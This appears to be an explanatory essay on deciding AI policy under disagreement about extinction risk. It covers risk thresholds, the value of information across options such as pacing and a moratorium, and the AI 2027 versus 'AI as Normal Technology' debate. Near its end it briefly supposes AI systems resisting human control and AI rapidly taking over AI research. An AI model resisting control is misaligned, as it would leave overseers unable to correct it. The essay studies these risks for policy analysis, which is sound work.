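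If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so people should keep using it. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once. The threshold is about 1.7% a year, so estimates of 1% and 2% from two experts would lead to different decisions, even though most people would think the experts nearly agreed. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

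If the risk is 1% a year, the next decision is how long to keep using AI. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop. The faster extra money loses its value, the sooner that point comes. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, it is best to use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

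Jones's second model is closer to the choice between the baseline and a permanent ban. Humanity faces the danger once, when it starts using advanced AI. If all goes well, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. To find the threshold, Jones compares the value of a future without AI to the value of one in which AI goes well. If the future without AI would be 95% as good, a risk of up to 5% is worth accepting.

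Jones also considers two cases in which AI brings greater benefits. In one, it halves the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the other, it brings a "singularity", an immediate jump to unlimited consumption. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Each doubling of income adds about as much as the last | Each adds half as much | Each adds a quarter as much |
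|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Jones finds the left-hand column unappealing because it implies that people would accept almost certain extinction for a chance at unlimited wealth, and notes that many economists prefer assumptions like those in the other two columns. In those columns, even unlimited consumption raises the threshold by only a couple of percentage points, because extra money soon does little to improve people's lives. Longer life raises it by more than 20 points, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money does in the model. Much of the argument about whether to build advanced AI should therefore be about its medical benefits.

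Jones's ban removes the whole risk, so under the threshold rule, its threshold of 4.9% means that giving up AI is a loss of 4.9 on a scale where extinction is a loss of 100. If the loss from the illustrative moratorium were 4.9 instead of 8, its threshold would be 9.4%. If the loss were 29, as it would be if AI could also halve the death rate, the threshold would be about 58%, and even the adviser who puts the risk at 50% would reject the moratorium. These figures overstate the loss from a temporary moratorium, which would only delay the medicines, but they show that two advisers' views about medicine can determine whether their views about catastrophe matter.

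### Spending money to reduce the risk

A government can also let AI development continue and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes advanced AI will be built and asks how much making it safer is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and Jones argues that AI may be at least as dangerous.

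In the main case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. No government spends anywhere near this much. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%, and if it is 2%, the best share is 23.2%.

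Spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. By Jones's approximation, the threshold in the main case is a risk of about a third of 1%. That result is less secure if the inputs are uncertain. When Jones varied them across 10 million simulations, the average best share was 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing. Those were mostly cases with a low risk or ineffective spending. Whether spending works can therefore matter as much as whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%. The advisers who put the risk at 5% and 50% are both so far above the threshold that they would probably agree on spending a good deal, though not on how much.

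### AI as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at far higher thresholds. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. The paper counts only the interests of people who are alive now.

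Bostrom first considers a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If success would give them those 1,400 years and failure would give them none, building superintelligence gives a higher life expectancy than never building it whenever the chance of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33.3%.

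The threshold also differs from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and in Jones's models poorer people are also more willing to gamble. A single threshold for a whole country therefore averages over people with conflicting interests.

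Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears dying in an AI disaster before turning 65 and finds the case for hurrying abhorrent. By Bostrom's simple formula, someone with perhaps 25 years left should accept a 98% risk of immediate death. A person can find that absurd without having made an arithmetic mistake. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would take a coin toss that either killed them or doubled their remaining years, even though their expected years of life would be the same. The formula also compares only building AI now with never building it, which leaves out waiting until AI is safer.

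Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the remaining risk by some percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m be the yearly chance of dying now, which is 1 in 40 in the model, n the chance after superintelligence arrives safely, which is 1 in 1,400, and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Some delay is worthwhile if the starting risk is above

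(m − n) / (m + s)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. The table gives thresholds for other rates. It also lists the best delays for our two advisers, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Threshold for any delay | Best delay if the risk is 5% | Best delay if the risk is 50% |
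|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.7 years |

If safety research is very slow, both advisers see no point in waiting, so their disagreement about the risk doesn't affect the choice. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the delays they prefer differ by more than nine years. If it is very fast, both want a delay, and the lengths they prefer differ by about a year. Anyone trying to settle this dispute should probably ask how fast safety research is going before asking how dangerous AI is.

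Giving less weight to the distant future lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Suppose safety research removes 1% of the risk a year. The adviser who puts the risk at 50% would not wait at all without discounting, but would wait 29 years with a discount of 3% a year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again not to wait.

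Safety research may not progress steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, and then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In that case, a few months of delay just before release could be worth more than the same delay now. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system and then pause before using it widely.

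### One percentage point a year

An informal rule in online arguments about AI policy is that slowing AI down is worthwhile only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The reasoning is the same as Bostrom's. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay would lose about as many lives as a one-point chance of extinction would on average.

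Bostrom's model is stricter than the rule. Another year of waiting must cut the risk by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile when the risk is low, and by about 1.2 points when the risk is 50%. The model is stricter because it gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average remaining lifespan, but it is more than three times the share of people who actually die in a year, so the model probably overstates the harm of a short delay.

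The rule doesn't specify a level of risk, but it implies a threshold. Suppose a five-year slowdown would halve the risk. For the adviser who puts the risk at 5%, the slowdown removes 2.5 points, or half a point a year, and fails the test. For the adviser who puts it at 50%, the slowdown removes five points a year and passes. The threshold is 10%, where the slowdown removes one point a year, the minimum the rule requires.

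Critics object that a society that always followed the rule would accept a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress, and would more likely than not be extinct within a century. Defenders reply that people face this choice only once, because once they have built superintelligence safely, they have nothing left to rush towards. This reply works for AI if building superintelligence is a single gamble, but it would not justify using the rule for every dangerous technology.

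Other people in these arguments would demand only a tenth of a point for each year of delay, or much less, because they think most people care more about their children growing up and humanity surviving than about defeating old age. At a tenth of a point, the threshold for the five-year slowdown falls from 10% to 1%, so both advisers should support it even if they still disagree about AI.

### The weight of future generations

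Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If we give those people any weight, the catastrophe becomes worse, while the drawbacks of an incremental measure or a short moratorium barely change. Suppose counting them makes the catastrophe ten times as bad, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 on the illustrative scale. The threshold for incremental measures then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the threshold for the moratorium from 15.6% to 1.56%, so the advisers at 5% and 50% both want the moratorium.

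Some people would accept much longer delays. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years and every year counts equally, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, but notes that under it, very long delays can be the best choice if they lower the risk.

Giving even a little weight to future people changes the results of economic models. In Jones's work, the best share of output to spend on reducing AI risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5% when he includes a future population the size of today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average adult.

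Putting more weight on the future can lower or raise the threshold for giving up AI, depending on whether AI extends lives. Jones tested this in the case where AI brings unlimited consumption. Without any medical benefit, the thresholds in the middle and right-hand columns of the table above fell from 7.1% to 3.1% and from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, both rose to 91%, from about 30% and 27%. Future generations would also enjoy the longer lives, so giving them more weight makes giving up AI a greater loss.

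Part of that jump comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high. But this compares using AI with never using it. If people could stop for twenty years and then build it more safely, later generations would still get their longer lives, and caring about them would be a strong reason to wait. The risk needed to justify a temporary ban could therefore be low even if the risk needed to justify a permanent one is high.

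### What the models leave out

Jones's growth model has no way to make AI safer. Jones points out that it may be best to delay using AI until further delay stops reducing the risk, and then to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses, but a programming error affected the results. With the corrected code, which Houlden announced in August 2025, a pause is best in some cases. Anyone quoting such results should check how much they depend on the details.

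Nobody knows how much safety research a delay would allow, or how much that research would help. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this uncertainty. It starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk at full speed, and asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. In one plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years. If it is much less productive, no plan can keep both promises. Gan doesn't put the risk and the lost value on one scale, so readers have to decide how to weigh them before they can get a threshold.

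The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, which would lower the risk worth accepting. Under the same assumption, a deal that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would meet Bostrom's 97% threshold just as a 97% chance that everyone dies would.

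The people deciding whether to build superintelligence may not use society's threshold. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. As a result, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company would launch at any risk below 20% but faces 30%, so it waits. If a new technique lowers the risk to 15%, the company launches, and the world faces a 15% risk that it had been avoiding.

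Finally, the models assume that someone can choose a delay and get it. Bostrom warns that the results don't support any particular policy on their own, and lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, so that a pause removed a smaller share of the risk. Chips might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary pause might become permanent, which would increase the losses from pausing, and a pause that came too early might make people unwilling to try again. Each of these problems would raise the threshold for a pause by an amount that depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks a leading company that pauses by using up its own lead avoids many of them, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

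## How adding or removing an option changes which disagreements matter

A minister can use thresholds to see whether two advisers would choose differently, but not how much harm following the wrong one would do. If two options are almost equally good at the disputed levels of risk, guessing does little harm. Economists measure the stakes by the *value of information*, which *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) defines as the best expected result when the decision-maker has the information before choosing, minus the best expected result without it.

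### What an answer is worth

Suppose the minister thinks the adviser who puts the risk at 5% and the adviser who puts it at 50% are equally likely to be right. The minister's own estimate is then the average, 27.5%. If the only options are the baseline and incremental measures, the incremental measures are better, with an expected loss of 24.95. A study that revealed which adviser was right would not change the choice. The expected loss would be 4.7 if the first adviser was right and 45.2 if the second was, which still averages 24.95, so the study is worth nothing.

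If a moratorium is also available, it is the best choice at a risk of 27.5%, with an expected loss of 19. After the study, the minister would choose incremental measures if the risk was 5%, for a loss of 4.7, and the moratorium if it was 50%, for a loss of 28. These average 16.35, so the study reduces the expected loss by 2.65, on the scale where a catastrophe is 100. That is about a third of the loss the moratorium itself causes. The whole benefit comes from the case where the 5% adviser is right, because the minister then avoids an unnecessary moratorium.

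Real studies make mistakes, and even a fairly accurate one can be worthless. Suppose a study identifies the right adviser three times out of four. If its result supports the 5% adviser, the minister's estimate falls from 27.5% to 16.25%. That is still just above the moratorium's threshold of 15.6%, so the minister imposes the moratorium whatever the study finds. A study that was right nine times out of ten would be worth about 1.5.

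*Revelation Control* (2026), a mathematical paper on gathering information, makes the general point that information can improve predictions and still have no value for a particular menu of actions. A decision-maker may also need only a small part of the information about a complicated subject. The minister doesn't need to know how AI systems work in detail, or even the exact risk, if a study can establish whether the risk is above or below 15.6%.

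### Disagreements that cross a threshold but hardly matter

Even when a disagreement crosses a threshold, settling it may reduce the expected loss very little. Suppose the minister has only the baseline and incremental measures, and thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The threshold between the two options is 2%, so the advisers at 1% and 5% favor different options. Without a study, the minister would choose incremental measures, for an expected loss of 2.9. A study that settled the disagreement would lower the expected loss to 2.85. That reduction of 0.05 is about a fiftieth of the reduction from settling whether the risk is 5% or 50% when a moratorium is available.

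Incremental measures have small downsides and are only mildly effective, so choosing wrongly about them adds little loss. Adopting them unnecessarily at a risk of 1% adds a loss of 0.1, and wrongly doing without them at 5% adds 0.3. By contrast, wrongly imposing the moratorium at 5% adds 5.3, and wrongly rejecting it at 50% adds 17.2.

The value of a study also depends on the minister's starting estimate. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, a paper in decision analysis, finds that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more they prefer one of them. Suppose the options are the baseline, incremental measures and the moratorium, and a study is equally likely to raise or lower the minister's estimate by 10 percentage points. The study is worth 2.5 at a starting estimate of 15.6%, where incremental measures and the moratorium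 are equally good. It is worth 1.4 at 20%, 0.15 at 25%, and nothing at 30%, because the minister would choose the moratorium whatever the study found.

### Adding a middle option

So far the minister's strong option has been a moratorium. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, as several of the 2026 proposals would do. If pacing costs 2 and cuts the risk by 40%, it falls between incremental measures and the moratorium in both cost and risk reduction, and its expected loss is 2 + 60p. Pacing becomes better than incremental measures when the risk exceeds 6%, and the moratorium becomes better than pacing above 30%. With all the options available, the thresholds are 2%, 6% and 30%, and the old 15.6% threshold between incremental measures and the moratorium no longer matters.

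At 27.5%, the minister would now choose pacing, with an expected loss of 18.5. After a perfect study, the minister would still choose incremental measures at 5% and the moratorium at 50%, for an average loss of 16.35. The value of the study falls from 2.65 to 2.15 because pacing is a reasonable choice even without the study's result.

An option like this can end a dispute over what to do. If one adviser puts the risk at 10% and another at 25%, they disagree about what to do when the strongest alternative to incremental measures is a moratorium, and settling the matter is worth 1.4. Once pacing is available, both prefer it, so the minister can follow both advisers even though their views of AI are as far apart as before.

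Adding pacing also makes some disagreements matter that didn't before. Advisers at 20% and 50% would both have chosen the moratorium, but when pacing is available, the adviser at 20% prefers to slow down without stopping. The table gives the value of settling several disagreements, assuming the minister thinks the two figures in each are equally likely.

| Disagreement about the risk | Baseline and incremental measures only | With pacing added | With the moratorium added | With both added |
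|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5% or 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5% or 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 2.65 | 2.15 |
| 10% or 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 20% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Settling the widest disagreement, between 5% and 50%, is worth only 0.15 if pacing is the strongest option available. The two figures lie on opposite sides of the 6% threshold, but pacing is nearly as good as incremental measures at 5%, so the minister could choose pacing and lose little if 5% turned out to be right.

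Adding pacing as an option lowers the value of a perfect study of this disagreement, but it can raise the value of a flawed one. When the choice was between incremental measures and a moratorium, the study that was right three times out of four was worthless, because the minister would have imposed the moratorium whatever it found. With pacing available, the minister would pace if the result put the probability at 16.25% and impose the moratorium if it put it at 38.75%, so the same study would be worth about 0.9. Rough answers are often easier to get than exact ones, so a middle option may make research more useful in practice.

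### Which options make information more valuable

The table shows no simple rule, and economists long thought there might not be one. *The Determinants of Information Value*, which drew together the general results, found that features of the decision and the decision-maker have no consistent effect on how much information is worth. But Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives an exact condition for one kind of change, adding a single option.

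The condition is easiest to see on a graph with the risk estimate, from 0% to 100%, on the horizontal axis and expected loss on the vertical axis. Each option is a straight line. The baseline starts at 0 and climbs to 100. Incremental measures start at 0.2 and climb a little more slowly, while the moratorium starts at 8 but climbs less than half as fast as the baseline. The minister wants the lowest line at each level of risk, which is the baseline up to 2%, incremental measures from there to 15.6%, and the moratorium after that. Together, these segments form a rising path that bends at each threshold and is less steep after each bend.

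A straight line joining the points on the path at 5% and 50% has a height of 16.35 at the halfway point, 27.5%. This is the average loss if the minister learns the answer before choosing. The path is at 19 there, which is the loss if the minister has to choose without learning it. The gap of 2.65 is the value of the information. Without the moratorium, the path is straight between 5% and 50%, so there is no gap. Information about the risk has value only if the path bends between the probabilities that the information might lead the minister to. A sharper bend makes a bigger gap, which is why the slight bend at 2% adds so little.

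Adding an option can create new bends or smooth out old ones. Whitmeyer proves that adding one option makes information at least as valuable as before, for every starting belief and every kind of evidence, exactly when the option is *refining*. A refining option becomes the best choice at some beliefs, and a single existing option was previously best at all of them. The moratorium is refining when the minister already has the baseline and incremental measures. It becomes the best choice above 15.6%, where incremental measures had been best, and the bend at 2% remains.

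Adding pacing is not a refinement if the moratorium is already on the list. Pacing replaces incremental measures as the best option between 6% and 15.6%, and the moratorium between 15.6% and 30%, so the curve has two gentler bends instead of one sharp one. The estimates of 10% and 25% both lie on the new straight stretch, so the line connecting them leaves no gap below it. By Whitmeyer's theorem, any option that takes over from two others reduces the value of some evidence for someone.

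The order in which options become available therefore matters. If pacing becomes available before a moratorium, it is refining, because it displaces only incremental measures. A minister who thinks a moratorium is impossible should expect a pacing proposal to make evidence about the risk more valuable, or at least no less valuable, but for a minister who thinks a moratorium is possible, the same proposal could make some of that evidence worthless.

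When the only uncertainty is a single risk estimate, a refining option must be the best choice either when catastrophe is certain or when it is impossible. Each option's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the risk estimate, and two straight lines cross at most once, so a new option can't beat an old one only in the middle of the old one's range. A compromise between existing options is therefore never refining in this case.

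In Whitmeyer's example, a patient has hurt a hand, and the injury may be a sprain, a simple break, or a break in which the bone has moved out of place, so a single probability can't describe the doctor's uncertainty. At first the doctor can only do nothing or put on a cast. If the insurer starts paying for surgery, the doctor has a third option, which is risky and worthwhile only if the doctor is confident that the bone has moved. Surgery replaces the cast in some cases and doesn't change the choice between a cast and nothing, so every X-ray or examination is worth at least as much as before.

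Suppose the insurer pays instead for stretching and rehabilitation exercises, which are better than nothing for a break but worse than rest for a sprain. Before this, a doctor who thought a sprain and a break equally likely would have welcomed any evidence, because a slight hint either way would settle whether to use a cast. Once the exercises are available, the doctor prescribes them and can ignore slight hints. In the AI debate, a moratorium is like the surgery and pacing is like the exercises, at least for a minister who already had the option of a moratorium.

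Whitmeyer's condition covers every possible starting belief, but a minister usually has only one, so a simpler test can settle the question. If the new option would not change what the minister would do today, it can't make any evidence less valuable, because the expected result without evidence stays the same and the expected result with evidence can't get worse. For example, a minister whose estimate is 5% would choose incremental measures with or without pacing on the list. For that minister, a study equally likely to move the estimate to 1% or 9% is worth 0.05 without pacing and 0.5 with it.

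The theorem also bears on how much information people will gather. If the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, a decision-maker who gains a refining option will choose to gather at least as much information as before. Whitmeyer shows that with three or more possibilities, such as catastrophe through misuse, catastrophe through loss of control, and no catastrophe, the decision-maker may instead look for different evidence, rather than more or less of it. A government that started to consider a moratorium might therefore switch its research money from one question about AI to another without spending any more.

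De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, questions whether a new option being refining is enough to guarantee the result, and adds a second condition. When the list of options is finite, the second condition seems to follow from the first. If the new option still beat the one it partly replaced beyond the edge of that option's range, it would also beat the neighbouring option near the edge, so it would not be refining.

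### Taking options away

Removing an option usually lowers the value of information. Removing the moratorium from the list of three, for example, cuts the value of settling the disagreement between 5% and 50% from 2.65 to zero. Whitmeyer proves that a removal can make information more valuable in every case only if it takes away every option that was the best choice at some belief, leaving the decision-maker with options that were never worth choosing before. Removing an option that nobody would ever have chosen makes no difference.

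Removing an option can make some evidence more valuable and other evidence less valuable to the same minister. Without pacing, the value of settling whether the risk is 10% or 25% rises from 0 back to 1.4. But suppose a study has a 1 in 20 chance of raising the minister's estimate from 17.5% to 46%, and otherwise lowers it to 16%. With pacing available, the study is worth 0.16, because the higher estimate would move the minister from pacing to a moratorium. Without pacing, it is worth nothing, because the minister would choose the moratorium whatever the study found.

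Someone might remove the middle option to encourage people to find out the truth. Whitmeyer discusses an earlier result by Szalay, who found that an employer can sometimes benefit from removing an employee's intermediate options, because this gives the employee a stronger reason to investigate. The result depends on the employer knowing what the employee already believes and how the employee can learn more.

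Ruling out pacing would make information more valuable to a minister torn between 10% and 25%, but it would leave the minister worse off. With pacing available, the minister's expected loss is 12.5 without any research. If pacing is ruled out, the expected loss is 15, and even a free and perfect study only lowers it to 13.6.

### Separate decisions and policy packages

Policy options can be alternatives, but governments often adopt several at once. De Lara's 2025 paper compares the two cases with the example of a customer who plans to order a starter at an unfamiliar restaurant. If the customer can order a dessert instead, information about the restaurant may become more or less valuable. If the customer can order a dessert as well, and enjoys each dish regardless of the other, that information becomes at least as valuable as before, whatever the customer's initial beliefs.

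De Lara proves that information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another, for every belief and every kind of evidence, if and only if the first decision is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision with its own payoff. The value of information in the combined problem is the sum of its values in the two parts.

This agrees with Whitmeyer's theorem. Adding the moratorium to the first two options is equivalent to adding a separate decision about whether to upgrade from incremental measures. The upgrade costs an extra 7.8 and removes a further half of the original risk. Adding pacing when the moratorium is already available can't be described this way, because pacing replaces part of two options at once.

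Suppose the minister must also decide whether to protect hospitals against cyberattacks by AI models that already exist, which none of the other policies would affect. The protection costs 1. It prevents harm worth 2 if the 50% adviser is right about AI and 0.2 if the 5% adviser is right. Without knowing who is right, the minister would buy the protection, for an expected gain of 0.1. Knowing the answer, the minister would buy it only if the 50% adviser was right, for an average gain of 0.5. Settling the disagreement is therefore worth 0.4 for this decision, on top of the 2.15 it is worth for the choice among the four AI policies. A disagreement that matters slightly to many separate decisions may be worth settling for all of them together.

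The policies in most AI policy packages act on the same risk, so the choice of one affects the value of the others. Suppose the minister can choose the baseline, incremental measures or the moratorium, and can combine any of them with a safety research programme that costs 1.5 and removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The programme is worth more alongside incremental measures than alongside the moratorium, which leaves less risk to remove. Adding the programme lowers the value of settling whether the risk is 10% or 25% from 1.4 to 1.1, because incremental measures combined with research are a fairly good choice at both. Someone assessing a package should therefore calculate the expected loss of each combination and compare the combinations as single options.

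### Assumptions behind the calculation

These calculations assume one decision-maker, but as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out, a treaty against further progress towards superintelligence would need several heads of government to decide together.

When other people have to cooperate, the value of information depends on who else learns it. Suppose pacing is unavailable and the minister can only try for a moratorium, with the 30% chance of success and the loss from failure assumed earlier. Settling whether the risk is 5% or 50% is then worth about 1.1 instead of 2.65. If a finding of 50% also convinced foreign governments, and so raised the chance of success to 60%, it would be worth about 3.9. Publicity could also do harm, because evidence that AI was about to become very powerful might persuade a rival to hurry, and a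 government might then wish that nobody had published it. The simple calculation leaves this out because it assumes a single decision-maker, who can always ignore information, so the value is never negative. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* points out that acquiring information publicly can also affect the decision-maker's own prior judgements, and so what the information is worth.

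These calculations also assume that people agree about what each option costs and how well it works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that existing analyses of catastrophic risk are difficult to use to compare policies, and that experts disagree about how the scenarios would unfold and which figures to use. Changing one figure can make a large disagreement almost irrelevant. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected "pragmatic mitigations" to cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by about 44%, although they still put several kinds of AI risk at 10% or more afterwards. If the illustrative incremental measures worked that well at the same cost, the moratorium's threshold would rise to about 49%, and settling a disagreement between 5% and 50% would be worth only 0.1.

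A minister who doesn't know whether incremental measures cut the risk by 10% or 44% can use the same method to value finding out. At a risk estimate of 27.5%, and with the moratorium as the only other serious option, learning the answer is worth 1.7. Learning which adviser is right is worth more, 2.65 when the cut is known to be 10%, but a trial of testing rules might be much easier to run than a study that settles the chance of catastrophe.

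Policymakers' values can also determine whether a disagreement about risk matters, and research on AI will not settle disagreements about values. A minister who gives future generations enough weight to want the moratorium whether the risk is 5% or 50% would gain nothing from learning which estimate is right.

Finally, the calculation covers only the options already on the list. Research into whether AI systems would resist human control might discover a cheaper way of controlling them, but these figures would not include the value of that discovery. They also leave out options that become available only later, and those options can make it worth learning something that doesn't affect today's choice.

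## Testing real expert disagreements against the options

The minister's advisers are invented, and each one's view is a single number. Real experts publish long arguments, often without saying what they would choose from a given list of options. To find out whether a real dispute matters, a minister can take two publicly defended positions, give both sides the same written list of options, and ask each side to rank them all. The minister then marks every pair of options that the two sides rank in opposite orders, because the dispute can affect the decision only at those pairs.

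For example, one adviser might put the risk at 10% and another at 80%. With the illustrative numbers, they would rank the four options as follows.

| Option | Expected loss if the risk is 10% | Rank | Expected loss if the risk is 80% | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 3 | 80 | 4 |
| Incremental measures | 9.2 | 2 | 72.2 | 3 |
| Pacing | 8 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Moratorium | 12 | 4 | 40 | 1 |

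Both advisers prefer pacing to incremental measures, and incremental measures to the baseline. They disagree only about the moratorium, which one ranks first and the other last. They would therefore be on the same side in a debate about a testing law, but not in one about a ban.

If the minister asked each adviser only for a favourite, one would say pacing and the other a moratorium. The minister would not learn that both prefer pacing to a testing law alone. If a moratorium were impossible, the minister could follow both advisers by choosing pacing.

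Few experts have ranked such a list, so the minister would have to infer much of the ranking from their writing and ask them about the rest.

### Two views of where AI is heading

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and then quickly improving until it far exceeds human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world.

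In November 2025, members of both teams wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams expected AI to remain an ordinary technology until someone built "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well but faster and more cheaply. They thought this would probably not happen before 2029, but that if it happened within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

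They disagreed about what happens after that. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years.

Much of the gap comes from different ideas about what slows AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, and that hospitals, courts and other institutions are slow to trust new tools with important decisions. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace. Both sides cite data on doctors' use of chatbots. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked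 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, only one percentage point more than in 2023.

The project's forecast depends on AI companies using their own models to do research, and not much on doctors. No hospital board or regulator stands in the companies' way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real use.

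### Where the two rankings part

The joint essay also lists policies that both teams support. Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training. Governments should strengthen whistleblower protections and hire people who understand the technology. Nobody should give today's AI systems control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Both teams also want more research on making AI behave as people intend, and want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to make very rapid progress.

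The table sets these policies beside some others that the two sides have discussed separately.

| Option | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor | Do the sides part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, safety reports and whistleblower protection | Supports | Support | No |
| More technical expertise in government | Supports | Support | No |
| Keeping today's AI out of control of critical systems | Supports | Support | No |
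| Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run | Does not want a ban aimed at them | Support, with caution | Partly |
| Limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by treaty | Supports some limits | Oppose, with few exceptions | Yes |
| Slowing or pausing the most advanced AI | Proposes several ways to do it | Oppose restrictions on development | Yes |

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many people have access to powerful AI. They think such policies are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also think the policies would do harm. If most of the economy ran on two or three models, a flaw in one would spread everywhere, as computer worms did when most people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers could study the best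 systems. They accept that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that the open models they favour might make one harder to control.

The AI Futures Project calls part of this a strawman, saying it does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It expects the companies' own systems to become dangerous well before open ones do. It has in mind rules that bind the leading companies, or treaties such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. It thinks these would reduce the concentration of power as well as the danger from AI itself. So the sides seem closer on open models than on anything else they dispute.

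The timing of strong AGI probably matters a great deal for the last two rows but hardly at all for the first three. If Narayanan and Kapoor became convinced that strong AGI was five years away, they would have reason to rethink their opposition to limits, since they say in the joint essay that their framework would have failed in that case. They would have no reason to drop their support for audits. A government considering only audits therefore doesn't need to settle when strong AGI will arrive.

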